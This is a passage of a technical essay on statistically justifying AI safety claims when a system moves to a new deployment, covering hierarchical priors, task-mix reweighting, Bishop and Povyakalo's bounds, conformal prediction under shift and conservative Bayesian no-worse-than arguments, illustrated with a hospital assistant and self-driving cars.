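The number of demands cancels out, so 10 billion demands per product would give the same 75% as 10 million. For a product that has itself handled $n$ demands without failure, the same approximation gives a probability of $\ln n / \ln 2n$ of handling another $n$ without failure. This is 96% for 10 million demands and rises towards 100% as $n$ grows. It is far above the 50% that Littlewood and Strigini derived, because these priors give much more weight to products that almost never fail.

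Their results also show that the expected failure rate can be a misleading summary. After seeing the fourth product's own failure-free record, an assessor with one prior expects it to fail on 4% of demands, while an assessor with another prior expects 0.05%. The first assessor is nevertheless slightly more confident that the product will handle another 10 million demands without failing. She thinks it is probably nearly perfect, but the small probability she gives to its being terrible raises her expected failure rate.

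Littlewood and Wright don't claim that these priors are especially realistic. They say they would welcome criticism that their results aren't conservative enough, but would be suspicious if changing the assumptions led to much higher confidence. This seems the right attitude for a safety claim, though a developer with good evidence that deployments vary very little should be free to present it.

### Billions of queries from a handful of deployments

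An AI developer may have a billion queries from each of five large customers. The developer can then measure each customer's failure rate almost exactly, but has only five rates from which to predict a sixth. If the new deployment is exchangeable with the old ones, each of the six is equally likely to have the highest failure rate. Before anyone looks at the records, there is therefore a 1 in 6 chance that the new deployment will be worse than all five old ones, however many queries the records contain. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer needs nineteen old deployments.

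The hospital claim is less demanding, since the new deployment only has to stay below 10 failures per 10,000 tasks, even if the old ones did much better. Suppose the assessor fixes $b$ at 1 and again treats all values of $a$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To reach 95% confidence, she needs clean records from 15 deployments with 4,000 tasks each, 8 with 10 million each, or 7 with a billion each. Even these figures depend on a generous prior, under which a few perfect records are a sign that the whole family is close to perfect.

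Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more deployments isn't always best, however. In a simpler model, Littlewood and Wright suppose that a product either never fails in a given environment or fails there at one known rate. Suppose that rate is 10 per 10,000 and an assessor can choose how to divide 2,000 clean tasks between two old environments. If she thinks the product is more likely than not to be perfect in any given environment, she learns most about a third one from an even split. If she thinks the chance of perfection is less than about 12%, she learns most when all 2,000 tasks come from one environment. A clean run of 1,000 tasks wouldn't much change her mind about an environment where she expected failures, but a run of 2,000 might. These results assume that her prior for the share of perfect environments is a beta distribution.

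### Two-level models in AI evaluation

Researchers already use two-level models to evaluate language models, though they usually group results by task, language or person rather than by deployment. In *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, the same participants and experts judged several systems many times, so the researchers used hierarchical regression to avoid overstating their certainty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, partially pools results across five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. *DEPART* (2026) splits the differences in accuracy between languages into parts due to the language itself, how a particular model handles it, and the benchmark. A developer with enough customers could split failure rates in the same way to estimate how much they depend on the hospital and how much on the kind of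 work.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues come closest to what the developer needs. They group tasks into domains such as coding, each with subdomains such as basic Python and data science. They assume that failure rates in a domain's subdomains follow a shared beta distribution, so the estimate for a subdomain with little data also uses data from the others. The assessor gives ranges for her prior instead of exact values and gets a range of posteriors. The researchers contrast this with an earlier frequentist approach by Miller, at Anthropic, which widens the error bars when test questions come in related groups but has no shared distribution across groups from which to predict a new one.

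In their experiments, though, each domain has only two subdomains. That is very little evidence of how much subdomains vary, so a prediction for a third would depend largely on the prior. They also describe $\nu$ as the assessor's confidence in the average, "or equivalently" as how tightly the subdomains cluster. Littlewood and Wright treat these as separate quantities. An assessor can be sure that hospitals average 4 failures per 10,000 and still expect them to vary widely. Finally, the method requires every task to start in a fresh session, which rules out an assistant that carries notes from one task to the next.

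*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows how badly a two-level method can perform with only two groups. It combines several language models' guesses about the same statistical quantities. Each model has its own bias, so asking one model repeatedly adds little. In a simulation, the method's 90% intervals contained the truth 90% of the time when it was given how much the models' biases varied. When it had to estimate this from two models, the intervals contained the truth 86% of the time with one guess per model, and only 68% with ten. The extra guesses narrowed the intervals but added little information about how models differ.

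The same work shows that no way of combining the guesses can remove a bias that all the models share. Hospitals could have the same problem. If staff at all five old hospitals double-check the assistant's entries, their records will look consistent, and partial pooling will predict a low failure rate for a new hospital, even if nobody checks the entries there.

The seven failures at one hospital may also reflect its mix of tasks, as in the two accounting offices. Perhaps that hospital gave the assistant far more medication orders than the others did, and the assistant fails on such orders equally often at every hospital. The developer could then pool the hospitals' records separately for each kind of task.

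## Carrying a failure rate over to a different mix of tasks

A developer who sorts the records by kind of task can estimate the failure rate for a hospital with a different mix. Suppose the 20,000 hospital tasks on record include 2,000 medication orders, with 6 failures, and 18,000 other tasks, with 2 failures. The assistant then failed on 30 orders per 10,000 but on only about 1.1 other tasks per 10,000. Orders made up 10% of the recorded work. If they make up 40% at the new hospital, the expected failure rate per 10,000 tasks there is

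$$0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 1.1 \approx 12.7 .$$

The rate on record was 4, and the developer's limit is 10.

This calculation, called reweighting, keeps the failure rate for each kind of task and replaces the old shares with the new ones. It therefore assumes that orders are no harder at the new hospital. If patients there are sicker and take more drugs, the assistant might fail on 60 orders per 10,000 instead of 30, and the overall rate would be 24.7 per 10,000.

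Let $p_i$ and $f_i$ be the share and failure rate of each kind of task in the old setting, and $p_i'$ and $f_i'$ those in the new one. The difference between the overall rates is

$$r' - r = \sum_i (p_i' - p_i)\, f_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i'\,(f_i' - f_i).$$

The first sum comes from the change in mix and the second from changes within each kind of task. In the example, the rate rises by 20.7, of which 8.7 comes from the mix and 12 from harder orders. Reweighting corrects for the 8.7 but not the 12.

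The developer can often estimate the new task shares before the first deployment, because a hospital can count its past medication orders without using the assistant. The estimate may still be wrong if staff ask for different things once they have the assistant.

Averaging over test prompts also assumes a particular mix. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a calculation that averages a model's failure rates on 90 equally weighted prompts, then multiplies the average by the expected number of queries to predict incidents in deployment. This is correct for a deployment where each prompt accounts for 1/90 of use. With another mix of the same prompts, the overall failure rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest of the 90 rates.

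### A bound for a record without failures

If a system had no failures in testing, reweighting the results gives an estimated failure rate of zero for any new mix of tasks, so the developer needs an upper bound instead. Bishop and Povyakalo derived one for systems whose mix of demands differs between testing and use.

Suppose a system passes all $n_i$ tests of each kind $i$, and its unknown failure probability on that kind is $q_i$. The probability of this clean record is $\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}$. At confidence $1-\alpha$, the record rules out every combination of failure probabilities that would give a clean record a probability below $\alpha$. The bound is the highest overall failure rate, $\sum_i p_i q_i$, among the remaining combinations, where $p_i$ is now the share of kind $i$ in the new setting.

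Since $(1-q)^n$ is never greater than $e^{-qn}$, all the remaining combinations satisfy

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

This works like a budget, which is about 3 at 95% confidence. Raising $q_i$ by a small amount costs $n_i$ times that amount and adds $p_i$ times that amount to the overall failure rate. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the kind with the highest ratio of $p_i$ to $n_i$, which gives the bound

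$$\max_i \left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right) \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If the tests have the same mix as the new setting, every ratio equals $1/N$ and the bound is the usual $3/N$. The approximation can only make the bound too high, and it does so most when the worst kind of task has very few tests.

### Six tests of a rare kind

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests of five kinds. In the new setting, the share of the third kind rises by 10 percentage points and the share of the fifth falls by the same amount.

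| Kind | Tests | Share of tests | Share in new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

With the old mix, the 95% bound is about 1 failure per 1,000. With the new mix, the third kind of task has by far the highest ratio, and the bound becomes 0.102/6 × 3.0, or about 51 per 1,000. An exact calculation gives 40 per 1,000.

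The approximate bound rises by a factor of 51 because the third kind is 51 times as common as in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this scale factor as a loss of relevant tests. The developer could draw at most 3,000/51, or about 59, tests from the record in the proportions of the new mix. That sample would include all 6 tests of the third kind and about 24 of the 1,500 tests of the fifth. The other 2,941 tests don't lower the bound, because the record has too few tests of the third kind to keep those proportions in a larger sample.

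A developer who knows which kind of task will become more common needs few extra tests. If it is the third kind, another 300 clean tests of that kind would bring the bound back to about 1 per 1,000. If the developer knows only that some kind may rise by 10 percentage points, the bound after those 300 tests is about 2.3 per 1,000, because the first kind is then the worst case. (The paper prints 2.2, but its formula gives 2.28.) Adding 300 clean tests of every kind, or 1,500 in total, would keep the bound at 1 per 1,000 whichever kind rose. A developer who knows nothing about the new mix would need about 3,000 clean tests of each kind.

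The same reasoning applies to what the hospital developer should test next. Suppose 60 of the 600 clean tasks in class C were medication orders. If orders make up 40% of the new hospital's work, the bound rises from 50 per 10,000 to 200, because only 150 of the 600 tasks are relevant. The developer still needs about 2,400 more clean tasks to support the claim, but now about 1,140 of them must be orders. If it collected 2,400 more clean tasks in the old mix, only 240 would be orders, and the bound would be 40 per 10,000, four times the limit.

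### Kinds with no tests, and kinds that are too broad

Suppose 2% of the new hospital's tasks use a drug-ordering tool that doesn't appear in the record. The bound is then at least 200 failures per 10,000 tasks, because the record doesn't limit how often these tasks could fail. In the worst case, they all fail, and the other kinds of task still fail as often as the record allows. To claim fewer than 10 failures per 10,000, the developer would need untested kinds to make up less than 0.1% of tasks.

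Just 60 or so direct tests of the new tool, with no failures, would reduce its ratio enough to meet the limit, provided that the other kinds meet it too.

A developer can avoid a high bound by treating all tasks as one kind. If Bishop and Povyakalo's five kinds were merged, the single kind's share would be 100% in both settings, and the bound would stay at 1 per 1,000 however much the mix changed. Splitting a kind can raise the bound but can't lower it, because at least one part has a ratio at least as high as the whole kind's. If every task were its own kind, every new task would be untested and the bound would be 100%.

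This is the reference class problem again, because the developer can't confirm from the old record that a group's failure rate will be the same in the new setting. Sorting by topic may be much too coarse for a language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The model's failure rate could therefore differ greatly between two groups of users who ask about the same things but phrase their questions differently.

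Bishop and Povyakalo also apply their formula to parts of a program. They replace $p_i$ with the number of times an average run executes part $i$, and $n_i$ with the number of times the part ran in testing without a failure. An AI agent's tools could be treated as parts in the same way. Suppose the assistant wrote to patient records 900 times during its 600 tasks and would do so 4 times per task at the new hospital. The bound on failures from writing to records would be 4/900 × 3.0, or about 133 per 10,000 tasks. This bound is valid only if the chance that a call fails does not depend on the task that led to it, which seems doubtful for a language model.

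### Weighting individual tasks

Importance weighting extends the method to inputs that don't fall into a few kinds. Each old task gets a weight $w$, the ratio of its probability in the new setting to its probability in the old one. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed tasks divided by the number of old tasks. In the medication example, orders have a weight of 4 and other tasks a weight of 2/3, and the estimate is 12.7 per 10,000, as before.

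Uneven weights make the estimate less certain. Statisticians often describe the loss by an effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

In the record with six tests of the third kind, the effective sample size is about 498, far more than the 59 relevant tests. The two figures differ because effective sample size describes how much an estimate would vary if all kinds failed at similar rates, while Bishop and Povyakalo allow for the possibility that all the failures are in the third kind. They criticise an earlier formula by Ehrenberger that is equivalent to dividing 3 by the effective sample size. Here it would give a bound of about 6 per 1,000, when the correct bound is 40 per 1,000. A safety claim based on a clean record therefore shouldn't use effective sample size in place of the number of tests.

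Researchers also use weights to study rare failures on a single prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes sampling a model's outputs from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weighting the results to recover the original failure probability. If the altered distribution rarely produces some failures that the original does produce, their weights can become so large that the estimate is useless. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt doesn't measure how often users will send that prompt.

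### Conformal prediction when the inputs change

Conformal prediction limits errors by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose an assistant assigns billing codes. The developer takes past cases with known codes, scores each by how implausible the model rated the correct code, and finds a threshold that about 90% of the scores fall below. For a new case, the assistant lists every code that scores below the threshold, and a clerk chooses from the list. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, the list contains the correct code with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be long.

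The guarantee can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it by weighting the old scores as in importance weighting. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, for which the method gives a range of values instead of a list. The ranges were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time with the original mix, but 82.2% after the researchers changed it. Weighting raised the figure to 90.8%.

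Their proof has three conditions. The relation between input and outcome must be the same in both settings, so the method, like reweighting, doesn't correct for harder medication orders. Every input that can occur in the new setting must also be possible in the old one. Finally, the weights must be known, though in practice a developer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires a sample of new inputs but not their outcomes. This worked well for the aerofoils, but one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new. That would have made the input's weight infinite, so the researchers had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 99%.

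*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weighted method also requires the new distribution to be fixed in advance, independently of the data already collected. A hospital that reads the assistant's record and then gives it only the kinds of work it did well would violate this condition.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the method to language models. They consider it infeasible to estimate the weights from raw text, so they first convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Even then, a prompt from an untested kind of task, unlike any of the old prompts, can receive nearly all the weight, and the method then lists every possible answer. To keep the lists useful, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest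 weight among the old prompts. This weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the model's scores differ between the old and new prompts.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, using one subject to set the threshold and another to test it, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Without weights, several models missed the 90% target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median for every model but made the lists somewhat longer. The models were older, such as the Llama 2 series, and each question had only six possible answers. Lin and colleagues say that open-ended answers would need new scores and new ways to evaluate them. They also warn that a longer list doesn't make the underlying model more reliable.

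A 90% target is also far from the developer's limit of 1 failure per 1,000. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 old cases to give a useful list at that level, even with no change in the mix. This is fewer than the 3,000 clean tasks needed for a confidence bound because conformal prediction's guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over the samples of old cases that the developer might have drawn, and doesn't give 95% confidence about the threshold the developer actually set.

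### What must stay the same

All of these methods assume that some failure rates or relationships carry over unchanged. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask what someone must know about two populations to justify such an assumption. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so a researcher weights the effects by New York's age distribution:

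$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $z$ is age, $y$ is the outcome, $do(x)$ means the experimenters set the treatment to $x$, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula is correct if people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill has no effect on how people respond, but it varies with age, and age does. If the cities differ in skill only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the effect in New York is the same as in Los Angeles, and reweighting by skill introduces an error. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result does need adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the right formula depends on what caused the difference in skill.

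The hospital developer could make the same mistake by sorting tasks by request length. Long requests may fail more often because they concern patients with complicated histories. If requests at the new hospital are long only because its software pastes in a standard disclaimer, reweighting by length would overstate the failure rate. If the developer instead sorts tasks by the number of steps the assistant took, the mix depends partly on the assistant's own behaviour, and the hospital can't count those steps in advance.

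Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark each variable whose causes may work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both populations. For the hospital, the developer would mark the mix of tasks but leave failure on a given kind of task unmarked. A reviewer could then question that assumption by asking whether staff at both hospitals check the assistant's entries. If the developer marked every variable, nothing from the old setting would carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A safety case should state its assumptions, since the claim depends on them.

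Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply this kind of causal reasoning to AI agents. They assume that an agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, using an internal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old setting. An observer who knows only that some part of the setting has changed, but not how, can't rule out any decision in the new one, however much old behaviour they have seen. Data about inputs in the new setting can help, but it isn't always enough. In one example, a medical AI developed mainly with younger patients moves to an older population, where 90% have high blood pressure instead of 40%. Even when the observer knows this, the paper's bound doesn't exclude either of the two treatments. These are worst-case results about which decision an agent prefers, so they don't give a failure rate, but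 they are a reason not to rely on the mix of tasks alone.

How often the unmarked parts stay the same has to be checked against data. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 replications of social science experiments at 65 sites to test how well the results at one site predicted those at another, after adjusting for characteristics such as the participants' age, education and politics. The prediction intervals contained the actual result less often than they should have, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

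More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standardised scale, the change within groups of similar participants was usually no larger than the change in the mix of participants. Intervals that allowed for a hidden change of that size were reliable, and much narrower than worst-case ones. The researchers limit this conclusion to sites that try to follow the same procedure and differ through many small accidents. Hospitals don't coordinate in this way, and they choose the assistant for their own reasons. A jump in the share of medication orders from 10% to 40% should therefore make the developer suspect that the orders are different too, but an unchanged mix would be only weak evidence that the orders are the same.

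## Arguing that the new setting is no worse than the old

Reweighting assumes that, for each kind of task, the assistant fails equally often in both settings. A developer may be unable to show this but still have reason to think that the new hospital is no harder for the assistant than the old ones. That judgement, held with a stated confidence, is a no-worse-than claim. If it is true, any upper limit on the old failure rate also applies to the new one, and the developer doesn't need to know how much the rates differ.

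Developers can make the same argument about a new version of a system in an unchanged setting. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that the mathematics is the same for a new version as for a new setting.

### Rules that accept the comparison

French railway law requires any change to a system to leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before. In the United States, a new medical device can follow a simplified route to approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. According to Littlewood and colleagues, practitioners make such comparisons informally. The researchers knew of no case where anyone had quantified their confidence in one.

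The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies the idea to new models. For a given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The last condition provides less assurance if the developer has not looked hard for such differences. A developer that meets all three conditions can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires.

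Nobody can tell how much confidence remains after a series of comparisons unless each one is given a probability. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model, and each has a 90% chance of being no worse than the one before, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are no worse than their predecessors is about 35%.

A single comparison can also be badly wrong. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, and the first Ariane 5 destroyed itself. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding than the old one.

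### Evidence that a setting is no worse

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes several kinds of evidence for a no-worse-than claim, and what could undermine each. Engineers may have fixed known faults, though a fix sometimes introduces a new one. They may have added an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only when the old one would have failed too. Or the old record may come from a stress test in which difficult tasks were more common than they will be in use.

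The stress-test argument also works for hospitals. The assistant failed on 30 per 10,000 medication orders, which made up 10% of its old work. If they make up 5% at the new hospital and are no harder there, the expected overall failure rate falls from 4 per 10,000 to about 2.6. The main advantage over reweighting is that the no-worse-than claim would still be true if medication orders at the new hospital were somewhat harder, provided that the assistant failed on fewer than about 59 per 10,000.

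The assessor still has to decide how sure she is. Salako and colleagues suggest basing her doubt on how often similar changes have made things worse in the past. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% confidence would be cautious, since programmers who try to improve a program are more likely to succeed than to harm it. In either case, the assessor chooses a reference class of earlier changes.

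### Reporting the worst posterior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such partial beliefs without inventing a full prior. She states only the beliefs she can defend. Among all priors consistent with them, she finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim, and reports that confidence.

The method is easiest to follow with one setting. Suppose the assessor is 80% sure that the assistant's failure rate at the new hospital is at most 1 per 10,000 tasks, and cannot defend any other belief about the rate. The developer's limit is 10 per 10,000, and the assistant has completed some tasks there without failing.

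The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 per 10,000, because a lower rate would make the clean record more likely and so raise her confidence. The other 20% must lie above 1 per 10,000. The worst prior puts all of it just above 10 per 10,000, because any of it at or below 10 would support the claim, and the further above 10 it lay, the more strongly a clean record would count against it.

Let $g$ be the lower rate, $\ell$ the limit, $\theta$ the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $g$, and $n$ the number of clean tasks. Her posterior confidence in the claim is then at least

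$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-\ell)^n}.$$

After 600 clean tasks at the new hospital, this is 87%. It reaches 95% after about 1,730 clean tasks, compared with about 3,000 for the frequentist bound. If the assessor had started at 50% instead of 80%, she would have needed about 3,270.

The gap between $g$ and $\ell$ is essential. If she were 80% sure only that the rate is below the limit itself, the worst prior would put 80% of the probability at the limit and 20% just above it. A clean record is about equally likely under two almost equal rates, so her confidence would stay at 80% however many tasks the assistant completed.

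Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing $\theta$ on experience with similar systems, such as the share that turned out to have no safety faults after engineers verified them in the same way. They have in mind self-driving cars with a simple backup system that engineers can check by conventional methods. An assessor would find it harder to justify 80% for a language model, which has no design that anyone can verify against a specification.

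Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to two systems. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst case is an expected failure rate of 11%, because the new system might always fail if either belief is wrong. After 1,000 clean tests the figure drops to 1.04 per 1,000, but more clean tests can never bring it below 1 per 1,000. To get a lower figure, the assessor would need a reason to think that the old system might fail much less often than 1 time in 1,000.

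### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The car doesn't change, but rain, darkness and heavy traffic occur with different frequencies. The safety claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, where a scenario is a short stretch of driving such as an encounter at a junction.

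The assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate in winter is at most 1 per 10,000, 80% sure of the same for summer, and 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the lowest possible confidence in the summer claim is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with a clean record of 1,000 winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

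Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer. The researchers describe their 90% figure as motivated by this difference, but it is a judgement and can't be calculated from the two percentages. Assuming nearly all failures happen in adverse scenarios, summer would still be worse if the car failed in them at more than about 1.6 times the winter rate. To judge how likely that is, the assessor would need evidence about low sun, cyclists and whatever else makes summer driving hard.

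The paper's results also can't be the guaranteed minimum, because the following prior meets all three constraints and gives lower confidence. Rates are per 10,000 scenarios.

| Prior probability | Winter rate | Summer rate | Is the safety claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 10 | No |
| 10% | Just above 10 | Just above 10 | No |

The winter rate is at most 1 in the first and third rows, which total 80%. The summer rate is at most 1 in the first two rows, which also total 80%. Summer is no worse than winter in every row except the third, and those rows total 90%. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 82.7% with no winter record and 84.7% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. A formula that Salako and colleagues derived for the same kind of constraints also gives 84.7%.

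On this calculation, the winter record replaces about 160 summer scenarios, which is close to the paper's estimate. To reach 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 1,730 clean summer scenarios without the winter record and about 1,570 with it, a reduction of less than a tenth.

The same numbers can apply to the hospital, with the old hospitals in place of winter. The developer has the 600 clean tasks from class C and none from the new hospital. If the assessor holds the same three beliefs, the old record raises her confidence in the claim only from 80% to 81%. No clean record from the old hospitals, however long, could raise it above about 83.5%. To be 95% confident before the first task at the new hospital, she would need to be about 98% sure that it is no worse than the old ones and have about 2,800 clean tasks from them.

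A no-worse-than claim may add nothing if the assessor isn't sure enough of it. Salako and colleagues found that her confidence in the claim doesn't affect the result when it is lower than her confidence that each setting meets the lower rate. In the hospital example, raising her confidence in the claim from 60% to 75% would make no difference.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

With the prior in the table, confidence doesn't keep rising as the old record grows. The figures below all assume 200 clean summer scenarios.

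| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |

A single clean winter scenario lowers confidence because it rules out the second row, in which the car always fails in winter but is safe in summer. That row was odd, but it supported the claim. As the clean record grows, it counts against the fourth row, in which the car is slightly too dangerous in both seasons, and confidence rises. Once the record is very long, it favours the third row, in which the car is perfect in winter and slightly too dangerous in summer, over all the others. This is because a car that never fails in winter is certain to produce a clean record, while one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure.

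Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for a car that moves from one city to another. Their assessor is 90% sure the car is about 100 times safer than human drivers in the first city, where it has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers in the second. If she is certain the second city is no worse, the car needs no further test miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a fatality, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million.

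The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that were enough for the first city. Zhao and colleagues reply that the assessor may be unwise to throw away what she knows from the old record and start again, even though the larger figure seems to favor doing so. They also say the comparison is uneven, because she began with a strong belief about the first city but believes only that the second is probably no worse. If she could defend the same 90% for the second city directly, she could start there with the shorter requirement.

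Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the prior behind these results, since few people believe that excellent performance in one setting is a sign of inadequate performance in another. They treat an absurd worst case as a reason to re-examine the evidence, because the assessor may have left out something she knows. She might be able to justify believing that a very low rate in the old hospitals would make a rate above the limit unlikely in the new one. Adding that belief would lower the probability of the third row and make a long old record worth more. But she would need a reason for the belief, and she can't get one from the old record. Salako and colleagues also warn against stating the beliefs in several ways and choosing the version with the best result, which they call "unethical and dangerous".

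Correlated tests can produce a similar reversal within a single setting. All the calculations so far assume that tasks fail independently, and Zhao and colleagues leave the effect of correlation to later work. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the assistant's failures are independent, with a rate of 1 per 10,000. She gives the other 10% to the hypothesis that failures have a common cause, a configuration fault that makes every task fail at 1 hospital in 500 and no task fail anywhere else. If this second hypothesis is true, a task at an unchecked hospital has a 20 in 10,000 chance of failing, which is over the limit.

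One hospital then completes a long series of tasks without a failure. If the common-cause explanation is right, the chance of a clean record is 99.8% whatever its length. If failures are independent, the chance shrinks with every task. The assessor's confidence in the independent explanation therefore falls from 90% to 77% after 10,000 clean tasks and to 31% after 30,000. She should be reassured about that hospital, since it evidently doesn't have the fault, but more worried about the next one than when she started. She would need to look at more hospitals to learn whether the fault exists.

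### Assumptions that only look cautious

Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing an old system's prior for a new one can be too optimistic once tests begin, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The assessor may miss this because the prior gives no credit for improvement and so seems cautious.

Suppose the assistant's failure rate at the old hospitals is equally likely to be 1 or 100 per 10,000 tasks, and the rate at the new hospital is certainly no worse. If the assessor uses the same two rates for the new hospital, 600 tasks without a failure would make her 99.7% sure that the rate is 1, because a system that fails once in 100 tasks would almost certainly have failed by then. But "no worse" also allows the new hospital to have a rate of 20 if the old rate is 100. A system with a rate of 20 has about a 30% chance of completing 600 tasks without a failure, so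 her confidence in the lower rate would be only 76%. Because the assistant fails less often in the worse case than she assumed, the test is less likely to reveal that its failure rate is still too high.

The error from reusing the old system's prior can be large. In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 per 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. With the old prior, the new system's expected failure rate is about 9 per million. But even if we are certain that the new system is no worse than the old, its expected failure rate could be as high as 26 per million.

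A prior that is cautious for one question can also be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues compare two quantities an assessor might report, her confidence that the failure rate is below a limit and the failure rate she expects on average, and each has its own worst prior. For the hospital, with 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 per 10,000 and 600 clean tasks, the worst prior for the expected rate puts the remaining 20% at about 19 per 10,000, well above the limit of 10. A developer might easily reuse that prior for the safety claim, because 19 looks more pessimistic than 10, but would then report 92% confidence when the true worst case is 87%.

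### Letting early use license later use

A developer who can't justify full deployment may be able to justify a small one, and then use its safety record to justify a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how quickly deployment can grow from stage to stage. They consider the probability that the system gets through the next stage without an accident, rather than a bound on its failure rate.

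Their assessor states one belief, a probability $P$ that the system has no faults that could cause an accident, so that its accident rate is zero. If it does have such faults, it causes an accident on each task with some unknown probability $q$. After $T$ tasks without an accident, the probability that the next $kT$ tasks are also free of accidents is

$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{T+kT}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{T}}.$$

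The assessor uses the value of $q$ that makes this probability lowest. If $q$ were tiny, the next stage would probably have no accident, and if it were large, an accident would probably have happened already, so the worst value lies in between. The result depends only on $P$ and $k$, the size of the next stage relative to the record so far. The table gives the $P$ she needs.

| Size of next stage relative to record | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
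|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If an assessor starts out 82% sure that a system is free of dangerous faults, and it then runs without an accident, she can be 95% confident that it will run for as long again without one. Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior gave only an even chance of this, because it assigned no probability to an accident rate of exactly zero. If the next stage is 100 times as long as the accident-free record, she must be almost as confident before the system's first task as she needs to be at the end of the record.

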